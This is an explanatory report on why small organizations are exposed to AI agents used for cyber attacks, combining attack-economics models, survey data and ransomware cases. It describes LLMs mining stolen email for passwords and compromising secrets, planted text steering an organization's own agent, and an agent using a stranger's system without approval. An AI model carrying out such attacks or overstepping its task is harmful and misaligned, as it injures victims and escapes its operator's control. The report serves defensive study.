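# Exposure of small organizations and local institutions to capable autonomous AI agents

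## What do small organizations lack, and which AI agents are in question?

Small organizations depend on computers about as heavily as large ones do but have far fewer people to look after them. A village clinic, a school district, a family firm and a small island state all keep payrolls, bank details and confidential records on networked machines, often with no security staff, no in-house lawyer and no money for a long recovery. Computer security specialists knew about this weakness well before artificial intelligence was involved. The new element is the AI agent, a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. An agent that a large bank could resist may still do serious harm to a clinic, mostly because of what the clinic lacks.

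Suppose someone tries to break into a large bank and a rural clinic through the same remote-access program, which has a known flaw. The program's maker released a fix three weeks ago. The case is invented, but it is ordinary for a rural clinic to have little IT staff. According to the Rural Health Information Hub, urban facilities may have a large IT team, while rural ones might have a single part-time IT employee.

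The bank keeps an automatic inventory of every machine that runs the program, and it installed the fix on nearly all of them within days. The clinic's technician works two days a week and spent the last four working days on new laptops and a broken printer. The technician has not seen the notice, so the clinic does not have the fix.

But suppose the bank missed a machine, as large firms do. Its analysts work through the night and notice a suspicious login. Nobody is watching at the clinic, and few would be watching at a small hospital either. Black Book Research's *Hospitals at Cybersecurity Crossroads* reports that 59% of 187 surveyed facilities had no round-the-clock monitoring or dedicated security operations center and left incidents to general IT staff. The respondents were leaders at hospitals with fewer than 150 beds, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity takes back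 seat at rural hospitals facing Medicaid cuts*. These figures come from a market-research company and deserve some caution, though it is hardly surprising that many small hospitals lack this monitoring.

The clinic is also less able than the bank to contain an attack. The bank has divided its network so that an attacker who takes over one machine can reach few others, and the night shift can disconnect that machine without asking permission. At the clinic, billing, records and telephones share one network, the technician is at his other job, and the nurse who finds the frozen screens doesn't know what to unplug or whether she is allowed to. An interviewee told TechTarget that at a critical access hospital (an American category for small rural hospitals) "all of us probably do five different job roles in a given day."

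To recover, the bank restores its data from tested backups and calls an incident response firm it already pays to investigate, contain and repair breaches. The clinic may well have backups, but it has never tried to restore from them. It must also find a response firm on a Saturday and ask what it charges for the first day.

The bank then turns to its legal department, which knows which regulators and customers to notify, checks whether the software supplier owes compensation, files the insurance claim and gives the preserved evidence to the police. The clinic also has to inform patients and deal with an insurer, but it has no legal department. Its manager is reading the insurance policy for the first time, and the only lawyer she knows is the one who drew up the clinic's lease.

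The clinic is short of both security capacity and legal capacity. *Security capacity* is the staff, money, tools and authority an organization has to prevent, notice and recover from attacks. Authority matters because a technician who needs a board vote before taking the billing system offline can do very little about an attack in the middle of the night. *Legal capacity* is the ability to answer claims, negotiate contracts, meet legal duties and pursue wrongdoers. The same small budget pays for both, so an organization that lacks one tends to lack the other, but a town can have a good attorney on retainer and nobody to install updates, and a ten-person software company can keep its systems updated and have no attorney. Legal capacity also matters when no one has broken in, since an agent can send an institution lawful demands that somebody has to answer.

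### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather ran regional security for a Swiss bank and later took charge of security at the Texas Education Agency, where she began with "a literal budget of zero, and no people," as she told O'Donnell-Welch in *Q&A*. She coined the term "security poverty line" and explained it in a blog post, *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011). Organizations below the line cannot afford effective security, let alone compliance with security regulations, usually because they lack IT money.

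The post mostly describes how one shortage leads to the next. An organization without IT money has no IT staff, or has one person who is too busy fixing and installing things to maintain what is already there. It therefore relies on outside suppliers, giving up control over its systems and letting those suppliers make decisions about risk that it should make itself. It keeps adding tasks to old hardware until the hardware fails. Nather's rough survey of what $2,000 would buy in security products turned up the oldest and least effective kind: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner to report problems the buyer could not afford to fix. Free software doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to know how to install and maintain it, and she asks who at the dentist's office does. Many organizations that fall below the line stay there, patching what they have and doing the minimum that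 will satisfy the auditor.

Nather's later definition, in Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023), is broader. She describes the security poverty line as the one "below which an organization cannot be effectively protected," and names four things that organizations beneath it lack: money, expertise, capability and influence. Capability means being in a position to act. An organization that does not run its own network cannot put controls on it, however much it spends. Influence means being able to make a supplier or partner change its practices, and a clinic with twelve employees has almost no influence over the company that sells its records software. A grant would solve only part of this. Advice also has limited use, because most guidance, tools and practice are designed for organizations above the line, according to Jisc's *Security Poverty* (2022), a summary of one of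 Nather's talks.

Nobody has said where the line runs, so the organizations below it cannot be counted. Nather partly concedes this in the 2011 post, when she challenges her profession to say what a fifty-person company should buy to manage its risk, even with an unlimited budget. The concept is more useful for explaining why weakness persists. An organization's position can also change. In the abstract of a later talk, *Falling Off the Edge, and How to Help*, Nather (2025) says that as little as one year's budget cuts, a breach, a pandemic or a war can push an organization with a reasonable security program below the line.

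### Large organizations can be weak too

Weak security is not limited to small organizations. A passage quoted in Schneier's *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security* places companies with a couple of hundred to a couple of thousand employees below Nather's security poverty line, because they hold data that attackers want but have no dedicated security staff.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) define "trailing-edge organizations" without reference to size. These organizations rely heavily on legacy software, staff their security roles poorly and struggle with basic practices such as installing security fixes quickly. "Leading-edge" organizations, many of them large technology companies, take the risk seriously and can change their defenses in time to matter, but they still get breached. Murphy and Stone cite the 2023 breach of Microsoft by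 Chinese-affiliated attackers, which the US government blamed partly on an inadequate security culture.

Murphy and Stone's main example of a trailing-edge organization is Equifax, one of the largest consumer credit reporting agencies in the world. In early March 2017, the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free component that Equifax used to build web applications, announced a serious flaw. The Department of Homeland Security alerted the company, which passed the warning to its staff. They finished patching within days but missed one application in an old part of the network. Intruders, whom Murphy and Stone identify as Chinese state actors, began their attack on May 13, and Equifax took 76 days to notice the unusual traffic and shut the application down. The breach affected 148 million people, or 56% of American adults by the count in the House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach*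 (2018).

Equifax had a security executive, a staffed IT department and regular audits. An audit years before the breach found eight deficiencies in its patch management and recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of machines, but the company let the deadlines pass. Its patching policy relied on employees remembering what software each application ran, and the two executives who shared responsibility for IT and security ran departments that communicated badly. Money was not the main obstacle. Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) reports the committee's finding that the company had failed to modernize its security to match its aggressive growth.

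The clinic and Equifax initially fail in much the same way, because nobody attends to a machine with a published flaw and an available fix. Equifax lost its chief executive and two other senior officers and paid at least $380 million to compensate consumers, but it rebuilt its security division and stayed in business. It was short of prevention and detection but had plenty of capacity to recover and to defend itself in law. A small trailing-edge organization is usually short of all of these. Some small organizations are better protected, however, because a firm that keeps nearly everything on a well-run cloud service inherits some of the provider's defenses.

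### What the surveys show by size

Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey as evidence of how common trailing-edge habits are. It found that 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. In a newer edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, the figures were 34%, 47% and 19% respectively.

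Averages like these mostly describe very small firms, because most firms are very small. The two-week update policy was in place at 73% of large businesses and 56% of medium ones, so firms with fewer than fifty employees must average slightly below the overall 34%. Two-factor authentication was used by 43% of micro businesses, 79% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. Only 21% of micro businesses had a formal incident response plan, compared with 76% of large ones. The table gives further percentages from DSIT.

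| Practice | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security training or awareness sessions in the past year | 14 | 33 | 54 | 84 |
| Formal policy covering cyber risks | 31 | 52 | 75 | 89 |
| Continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29 | 44 | 73 | 85 |
| Separate cyber insurance policy | 8 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| External security provider | 44 | 64 | 70 | 42 |

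The last row is an exception to the pattern, because small and medium firms hire outsiders far more often than large firms, which presumably have their own people. The outsider is often a managed service provider, a company that runs computer systems or security for many small clients. The numbers here give some support to Nather's point about dependence. In micro businesses, the people who answered as the person most responsible for cyber security were mostly owners, chief executives and other senior managers, and only 3% held a specific IT role.

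The share of micro businesses with two-factor authentication rose from 35% to 43% in a year, while the share of small businesses that had carried out a cyber risk assessment fell from 48% to 41%.

These answers are self-reported, and a policy of patching within two weeks doesn't guarantee that machines get patched, as Equifax showed. The survey also leaves out sole traders and all public bodies except educational ones, so it doesn't cover town halls or public hospitals. Evidence on American local government is thinner and more anecdotal. In Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, describes places where the head of IT might also be the school nurse, or the town clerk's grandson. The same article cites a survey in which 63% of state security chiefs were not confident that their state could secure the data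 of its agencies and public universities, and towns are probably no better off.

### Which agents, and acting for whom

An ordinary chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent pursues a goal by taking a step, looking at the result and choosing the next step, and can continue for hours. The agents that matter most for small organizations are *moderately capable*: they can chain known techniques to attack neglected systems, but nobody expects them to defeat a well-staffed defender. Such an agent can exploit the clinic's unpatched program because the flaw and its fix are both public. Axios reported in May 2026 that even big banks and federal agencies were working frantically to prepare for the most advanced systems, but moderate ability is enough to exploit known flaws that an organization leaves open for months.

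Murphy and Stone would rather ask how much additional risk a trailing-edge organization now carries because of AI than whether AI will favor attackers or defenders, the question in much of the writing on AI and cyber security. They argue that people who ask the second question assume a defender who notices the risk and can invest against it in time, which is not true of a trailing-edge organization. Their argument seems right for the clinic, because a tool that finds and repairs flaws is of little use there if the technician never has an afternoon to run it.

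An agent is also supposed to act for someone, who may be a criminal or a lawful user. Murphy and Stone expect attackers to hand over control of an attack while it is under way and only name targets and objectives themselves. Lawful users can also strain an institution. A parent might, within their rights, have an agent request every record a school holds and appeal every refusal, and the school secretary would have to reply.

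Organizations are also exposed through the agents they run themselves. A clinic that lets an agent read its email and book its appointments gives it access to patient data, and an outsider may try to steer the agent with text planted in a message. DSIT found that 21% of British businesses had adopted some AI tools, a category much wider than agents. Among businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices to manage its risks, and 31% had no plans for any.

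Finally, an agent may do harm that nobody asked for. Its operator sets a legitimate task, and the agent, without the operator's approval, carries it out by using a stranger's poorly secured system. The stranger may not know whose agent it was. Finding the operator, proving what happened and recovering the cost all take legal capacity that the clinic may lack, since its only lawyer handles leases.

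## Why were most small organizations left alone, and what changes when attacks become cheap?

Most people who neglect computer security come to no harm in a given year. Around 2010, close to two billion people used the internet, many without even basic precautions, but only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, treated this as a puzzle in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Security researchers often assumed that attackers will find the weakest point in any defense, in which case nearly everybody should have been robbed long ago. Herley's explanation, developed in several papers up to 2014, is that criminals have to make a profit and most of the attacks they could carry out would lose money.

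Small organizations have benefited in the same way. Murphy and Stone think that trailing-edge organizations have relied on "security by obscurity," meaning they were low-profile targets that criminals had no obvious reason to attack. This mostly worked, and after each quiet year managers saw no reason to spend more on security. Whether it still works depends on which costs were keeping criminals away.

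### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Herley divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. The cost of a *scalable* attack hardly grows. Once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs scarcely more than sending five million, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported from his 2010 talk. A *non-scalable* attack takes work on each person, so doubling the number of people attacked doubles the cost. Examples include researching a company's managers before writing to one of them and talking a bookkeeper into making a payment.

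Herley argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014) that nearly everyone online faces scalable attacks, but that these are a minority of the kinds that are technically possible. A criminal who attacks victims one at a time reaches far fewer, so each victim has to be worth more than average, and the criminal has to be able to tell which ones are. A bank is an obvious target, but a clinic with twelve employees has little money and looks much like thousands of other clinics.

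*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally let a criminal into someone's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. The clinic has similar secrets, such as who approves its invoices and which weeks the technician is away. A patient criminal could find these out, but it might take a day and lead to nothing.

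Much of the work that kept attacks on small organizations from scaling consists of reading, writing and trying things, which a language model can do for many victims at once.

### When does it pay to attack everyone?

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) puts the argument into a formula. A target is viable if attacking it yields a net gain, and the share of a population that is viable is the victim density, *d*. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain of *G*. Attacking any other target loses the cost of the attempt, *C*. An attacker who tries everyone therefore earns, on average per target,

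*dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*,

which is positive only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If 1% of the population is viable, for example, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

The following figures are invented to show how much depends on *C*, and do not estimate what criminals really earn. Suppose a criminal is considering 10,000 small firms, of which 100 would yield $20,000 each. If every attempt takes a skilled person a few days and costs $2,000, the 100 successes bring in $2 million and the 9,900 failures cost $19.8 million. The criminal loses an average of $1,780 per firm and would need a victim density of about 9.1% to break even. Now suppose an agent no more skilled than that person does the same work for $20 per attempt, and the firms are as weak as before. The failures cost $198,000, the criminal gains an average of about $180 per firm, and the break-even density falls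 to 0.1%.

| Cost of an attempt | Density needed to break even | Return per target at *d* = 1% | Return per target at *d* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 9.1% | −$1,780 | −$1,978 |
| $200 | 1.0% | +$2 | −$180 |
| $20 | 0.1% | +$180 | about $0 |
| $2 | 0.01% | +$198 | +$18 |

(Because *G* is net of cost, it would strictly rise to $21,980 when the cost falls to $20. Holding it at $20,000 changes little.)

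The last column shows the effect of basic precautions. A firm is viable only if it has money, a weakness the attacker can use and some way for the attacker to take the money for good, so removing any one of these makes it non-viable. If two-factor authentication and prompt updates reduced the 100 viable firms to ten, the criminal with the $20 agent would gain $200,000 from the successes and lose $199,800 on the failures. Few people would attack 10,000 firms for a profit of $200. But the bottom row shows that another tenfold fall in cost makes the attack profitable again. To keep attacks unprofitable, precautions have to reduce *d* about as fast as technology reduces *C*.

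The ten firms that took no precautions also escape in this example, because attacking so few firms would not cover the cost of finding them. Herley calls this a free ride for the worst-protected. A careless clinic has therefore depended partly on the precautions of other clinics, and it could lose that protection without changing anything itself. Herley accepted that this protection might not last. He wrote in the 2014 paper that if criminals were clearly making money from some category of target, such as American small businesses, that category would need additional protection.

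There is some evidence that criminals respond to costs in this way. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, spent more than six months building a reputation in related forums to get into a closed Russian market for criminal software. He studied 38 packages of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of particular software flaws, priced from $100 to $8,000, and compared the market with the security company Symantec's records of attacks. An exploit that cost twice as much had roughly half the odds of being found in large-scale use. This is a correlation from a small sample in one market, and exploits for less common uses may cost more and spread less for other reasons. But the result roughly fits Herley's account.

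### How false positives protected small victims

A criminal can rank firms by what is visible from outside, such as size, trade or software, and pursue only the most promising. This can be profitable even when *d* is below the threshold, so a low density does not guarantee safety. However, the ranking is never perfect. A target pursued for nothing is a false positive, and Herley argues that false positives are as much a problem for criminals as for doctors and makers of burglar alarms. To limit them, an attacker has to be selective, and therefore passes over many firms that would have paid.

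In one of his examples, the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If one target in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable targets. If one in a hundred is viable, it reaches only 34% of them. When viable targets become ten times rarer, the number of victims therefore falls about 24-fold.

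Attackers need very good information to pick out rare victims. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. For comparison, he cites figures in which a positive mammogram was about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it, and medicine had decades of data to work with. Criminals have to collect data by attacking people, and when viable targets are rare they have few successes to learn from, which Herley calls a Catch-22.

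Cheaper attempts weaken this protection even if the attacker's judgment stays the same. In the example of 10,000 firms, 1% are viable, and we can assume the criminal has the 90% ability from Herley's example. On his assumptions, a criminal who pays $2,000 per attempt does best by pursuing about 36% of the viable firms and 1.5% of the others. At $20 per attempt, mistakes cost so little that the criminal does best by pursuing more than 98% of the viable firms and about 64% of the others. Better judgment would also have a large effect on its own, since a criminal with 99% ability would pursue about 83% of the viable firms even at $2,000 per attempt.

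Agents may well improve attackers' choice of targets. Ordinary software can already scan all of the internet's older IPv4 addresses in a few minutes, but somebody has to work out what the results mean and who owns each machine. Murphy and Stone expect AI to do this by combining scans with other public records, so that vulnerable systems are found sooner. An agent could also use files stolen in one breach to identify other organizations with money to pay. Murphy and Stone do not measure how much any of this improves an attacker's choices, and an agent still cannot know who will pay until somebody does. But a group that makes thousands of cheap attempts learns more quickly which organizations pay than one that makes fifty expensive attempts.

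Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" is about the same problem. People who send letters about trapped millions could easily claim to come from somewhere less suspicious. Sending the letters costs almost nothing, but corresponding with those who reply takes hours, and most of them eventually realize it is a fraud. An absurd letter puts off everyone except the most gullible, who are the only people worth that time. If an agent handles the correspondence, the fraudster has less reason to put anyone off and can write something plausible.

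### More attackers, and fewer arrests

According to Murphy and Stone, most small organizations were left alone because there were far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. Attackers were scarce partly because the same skills could earn someone a comfortable living in the software industry. Murphy and Stone describe three forces that would change the economics of attacking one more organization.

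Delegating work to AI agents frees an attacker from supervising each attack. This matters most when many targets become available at once, for instance when someone publishes a batch of stolen passwords or finds a flaw in a widely used product. A gang of six who learn that 5,000 firms are exposed can work through only a handful, starting with the richest, before the others install the fix, but with agents they could try all 5,000.

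More people can also become attackers. Breaking into computers used to require at least basic computer science, which took a long time to learn. An AI system can coach a beginner through the steps, and Murphy and Stone think it may soon do all of the work. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues add in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that the agents don't have to be experts, since an attacker who can keep trying after failures needs only a small rate of success.

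Finally, attackers become harder to identify. Investigators look for reused tools, file-naming habits and working hours. An agent can write new tools and work around the clock, and it may have no information about its operator to reveal. Murphy and Stone expect more people to attempt attacks as a result, though they concede that investigators will develop new methods in time.

The last of these forces has the least certain effect on small victims. In Herley's model, internet criminals already run a negligible risk of arrest, and if that is right, there is little deterrence to lose. The arrests Murphy and Stone have in mind followed particularly damaging attacks. The police are unlikely to put that much effort into investigating an attack on a clinic, so Herley's assumption is probably closer to the truth in such cases. Harder attribution should matter more where an attacker would otherwise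 fear a government.

Another explanation for why small organizations were left alone is that criminals held back because too much damage would force governments to respond. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint would survive if attacks became cheaper. A few established gangs might keep to such an understanding, but many newcomers would find it much harder. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

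### Extortion tailored to each victim

Agents may also raise *G*, the gain from each success. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple model in which an attack's value is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. Criminals could study one rich victim closely or attack many victims in the same way. They could almost never study many victims closely, because that took too much labor.

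Ransomware usually encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. This works on many victims because nearly everyone wants their files back, but the demand isn't tailored to what a particular victim would pay most to protect, and a victim with good backups can refuse. Many gangs now also threaten to publish stolen data, often gigabytes of it, without knowing much about what it contains. A language model could read the files and base the threat on what it finds.

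Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. A conventional scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% of its hits correct. The scanner cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100.

The researchers then gave a model all of each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly inferred from one married trader's messages that he was having an affair with a colleague. Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or some tens of dollars per employee. The researchers said some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely but expected prices to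 keep falling. A small model available to them found passwords better than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

The experiment shows that a model can find compromising material without human help. It doesn't show that anyone would pay to suppress it, because the researchers did not attempt extortion. The emails also came from Enron, a very large company, and were written more than twenty years ago, when people were more willing to email passwords. A small firm's files may contain less compromising material. But a clinic or a school holds many other people's secrets, and it might pay to keep them private even if it could restore its data from backups. In that case, tailored extortion would increase both the number of viable targets and the gain from each.

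Small organizations may also lose the protection they got from using unusual software. Finding a flaw in a program costs money even if few people use it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker who spends even $1,000 finding one needs several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. Herley had already noticed the advantage of variety. In one of his examples, dividing the same viable targets among 20 different weaknesses cut the number of victims by a factor of 17.

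Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could make obscure programs worth attacking by having one examine 200 browser extensions (small add-ons to a web browser), each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe. The model cost $270 to run, but the researchers had to check its reports by hand and considered the method too expensive for criminals at the time.

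Using a language other than English may also offer less protection. When the researchers translated some of the Enron documents into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the conventional scanner found less than a tenth as many passwords as it had in English. The language model's results changed by no more than about 6%.

### Which brakes still hold?

Zhuo and colleagues write that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. Herley had already objected to similar claims about automated scripts. He argued that if attacks cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and people would ask why there is so little spam instead of why there is so much. He added that setting up an attack costs money even if running it is cheap, and that there is no particular reason to expect a script that finds dozens of victims today to find dozens more tomorrow.

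These objections apply to agents as well. Their operators have to pay for computing and servers and replace whatever defenders shut down, and they may also have to pay somebody to check the agent's work. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes hardly matter to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, the value of the attack falls by only 10%. That is fair when a failed attempt wastes a few cents of computing, but it is less convincing when a person has to investigate each false report. In their own test of browser extensions, 35 of 54 reports were wrong.

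Still, cheaper attempts lower the risk of running out of money before finding a victim, which used to stop beginners. Herley considers an attacker with $10,000 who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average. This attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding anyone, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run. At $2 per attempt, the same budget pays for 5,000 tries, and the chance of finding nobody falls below 1%. Criminals with little money or patience can then attempt schemes that once required capital.

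Attackers must also turn access to a computer into money, and agents help less with this step. Herley writes that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need "money mules," people who receive the stolen money and send it on by a route that can't be reversed, and each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. He concludes that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft far more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Using an agent to steal passwords faster does not increase the supply of mules.

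Ransomware gets around much of this difficulty because the victims send the money themselves. In 2014, Herley mentioned it in a single sentence, as something that worked best on people without good backups. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues described it as one of the most popular ways to profit from a break-in, with a well-developed supply of ready-made tools. The difficulty had therefore eased considerably before agents were involved. But a small organization such as a clinic still cannot pay more than it has or can borrow, however good an agent is at reading its files.

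Herley's remaining objection is that mass attacks are conspicuous. An attack that reaches millions of people alerts defenders, who block it, and other criminals, who copy it. Herley also observed in a talk that independent attackers compete for the same victims and so reduce one another's returns. Agents probably make attacks less conspicuous. They can vary their methods from one victim to the next, as Zhuo and colleagues note, which leaves defenders fewer repeated signs to look for. But agents should also make the competition worse, because they lower the cost of attacks for every gang.

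Competition protects victims only if it leads criminals to give up. If three gangs break into the same clinic and one of them gets paid, the clinic still has three intrusions to clean up. Criminals also don't know in advance that an attack will be unprofitable. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the density of victims tenfold, the gain fivefold, and their own ability to recognize a good target. The attacker earns almost 7,000 times less than expected, but can learn this only by attacking people.

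The harm to victims can also be far greater than the attacker's income. In 2017 a program called WannaCry spread from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It affected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, according to Murphy and Stone, while victims paid only about $250,000. Investigators attributed it to North Korea, and it is still unclear whether money was the purpose. Herley's model does not cover attackers who do not need a profit.

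## What has ransomware done to hospitals, towns and small firms?

Unlike whoever released WannaCry, most ransomware gangs need a profit, and for years they have made it by attacking hospitals, city governments and ordinary companies. People carried out these attacks, mostly with known methods and a lot of patience. The attacks therefore give a fair idea of what happens to a weakly defended organization when someone targets it. Cheap AI agents would mainly increase the number of organizations attacked.

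### Who does the work?

In a common arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service, developers write the malicious software and "affiliates" pay to use it in their own attacks, as McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explain in *Hacked to Pieces?*, a draft economics paper about attacks on hospitals. Affiliates can also buy the means of breaking in, for instance on the closed Russian market that Allodi studied. Suzanne Grimmer, who heads a unit at Britain's National Crime Agency, says in the BBC's *Weak password allowed hackers to sink a 158-year-old company* that criminals can increasingly get tools and services that require no particular technical skill.

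In Herley's terms, the developer's work scales because one program can encrypt any number of networks, but most of the affiliate's work does not. For each victim, someone has to get into the network, learn its layout, reach the machines the victim cannot do without, disable the backups and then negotiate. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers often have access for weeks or months before they start encrypting. These tasks probably require persistence and a working knowledge of networks more than brilliance, so a moderately capable agent could do much of the work.

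Attackers often get in by ordinary means. McGlave and colleagues name two typical routes, which are emails that trick an employee into clicking a link and known flaws in widely used software. Hospitals are vulnerable to both because their many employees exchange a lot of email and their older programs may go unpatched. The BBC also describes attackers guessing a password and phoning a help desk. A team leader at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the BBC that the hackers do nothing new and are "constantly finding organisations on a bad day." A clinic whose technician comes in only two days a week is likely to be caught unprepared more often.

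### Baltimore and St. Paul

In 2019, attackers used a program called RobbinHood to shut down several of Baltimore's city services and demanded $76,000 in Bitcoin. As with WannaCry, the damage far exceeded the money at stake for the attackers. Recovery cost more than $18.2 million, according to Built In's *Lessons From a Major Cyber Attack on a City Government*, or about 240 times the demand. The high recovery bill is a weak argument for paying, because payment would have saved only part of the money. A city that pays still has to find out where the intruders have been, rebuild the machines it no longer trusts and fix the flaw that let them in.

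Officials in St. Paul, the capital of Minnesota, noticed signs of a cyberattack on Friday, July 25, 2025, worked through the weekend and alerted the public on Tuesday, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Cyberattacks like the one in St. Paul cost U.S. cities millions* (2025). They shut down the city's digital infrastructure to stop the attack from spreading, and libraries and government buildings lost internet access. Residents could not use the online payment system. Emergency services such as 911 kept working throughout, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026).

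City officials soon said the incident "exceeded both internal and commercial response capabilities," in a statement that Comparitech quotes in *Ransomware gang takes credit for St. Paul cyber attack* (2025). In other words, St. Paul could afford to hire help, but the help available to buy was not enough. The mayor declared a state of emergency, and the governor called in 13 specialists from the National Guard's cyber protection unit, ASIS International reported. In a presentation that August, the City of Saint Paul (2025) also listed the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and two state agencies as partners in the investigation.

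A group called Interlock claimed the attack on St. Paul and demanded a ransom, though the city has not said how much. St. Paul backed up its systems regularly and refused to pay. Interlock then posted 43 gigabytes of stolen files, mostly from a shared network drive, out of the city's 153 terabytes of data, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul doesn't pay ransom for cyberattack* (2025). About 3,500 city employees had to reset their passwords, but they were paid on time. By October 22, almost three months after the attack, the city had restored only 75% of its systems, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack's fallout* (2025).

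St. Paul's immediate response to its cyberattack cost $2.5 million, or roughly $700 for each city employee, according to Hoodline. Officials say the full cost of improving the city's defenses will be higher. The state later authorized $1.2 million in disaster assistance, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*.

St. Paul seems to have handled this about as well as a city can. It had backups, a deputy chief information officer and a governor willing to call in the Guard, yet recovery still took months. Neither St. Paul nor Baltimore is a small town. A town with no dedicated IT staff would start with much less and depend more on outside specialists, and a team of thirteen that can do a lot for one city could not rescue forty towns in the same week.

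### How often do attacks disrupt medical care?

Hospitals have drawn the most careful research, because an attack there can injure people. Neprash and colleagues (2022) found 374 ransomware attacks on American health care providers between 2016 and 2021, with the yearly number rising from 43 to 91. Clinics were involved in 58% of the attacks and hospitals in 22%. To identify the attacks, the researchers took a security company's list of data breaches, compiled from news reports, official registers and criminal forums, and searched press releases, letters to patients and local news for mentions of ransomware.

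The researchers found evidence of disrupted care in 166 of the attacks, or 44.4%. Electronic systems went down in 156 cases, often sending staff back to paper charts. Providers delayed or canceled scheduled care in 38 cases and diverted ambulances in 16. The disruption lasted about 16 days on average in the 99 attacks where its length was known. Only one victim in five reportedly restored its data from backups, and that share fell from 35% in 2016 to 14% in 2021.

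Neprash and colleagues think many of their figures are too low. No rule made providers report disruptions, and more than a fifth of the attacks were missing from the federal register of health data breaches. They are surely right about the number of attacks, but the 44.4% share that disrupted care could just as well be too high, because the attacks nobody counted were probably milder than average. A hospital that turns ambulances away gets into the news, while a dental office that restores its files over a weekend may go unnoticed. For hospitals alone the share was nearly 75%, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*.

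The chief executive of Johnson Memorial Health in Franklin, Indiana, learned of a cyberattack on the hospital on October 1, 2021, just as staff were coming out of a surge of Covid patients. The hospital's small IT team spent months on the recovery, KFF Health News reports in *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients*. Neprash and colleagues cite news coverage of medical practices that closed rather than try to restore their systems, though they don't say how many.

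### Did patients die?

Economists had some reason to doubt that ransomware attacks on hospitals harm patients. McGlave and colleagues point to a large body of research on overtreatment, which finds that American hospitals often do more for patients without making them healthier. If so, a week of fewer scans and tests might do little harm. Testing this required data on deaths. The final version of their paper, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

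The researchers linked their list of attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. The draft describes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals. For each attack, they compared patients who were in the hospital on the day staff discovered it with patients admitted in the previous five weeks who had already gone home or died. People who are still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, so this comparison alone can't isolate the attack's effect. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at hospitals that had not been attacked, in the same state but a different hospital market, and subtracted one difference from the other. They then repeated the analysis using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later as the comparison group.

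The method relies on attacks coming at more or less random times. Neprash and colleagues checked whether admissions, revenue or death rates in the week before an attack predicted its timing, and found that they did not.

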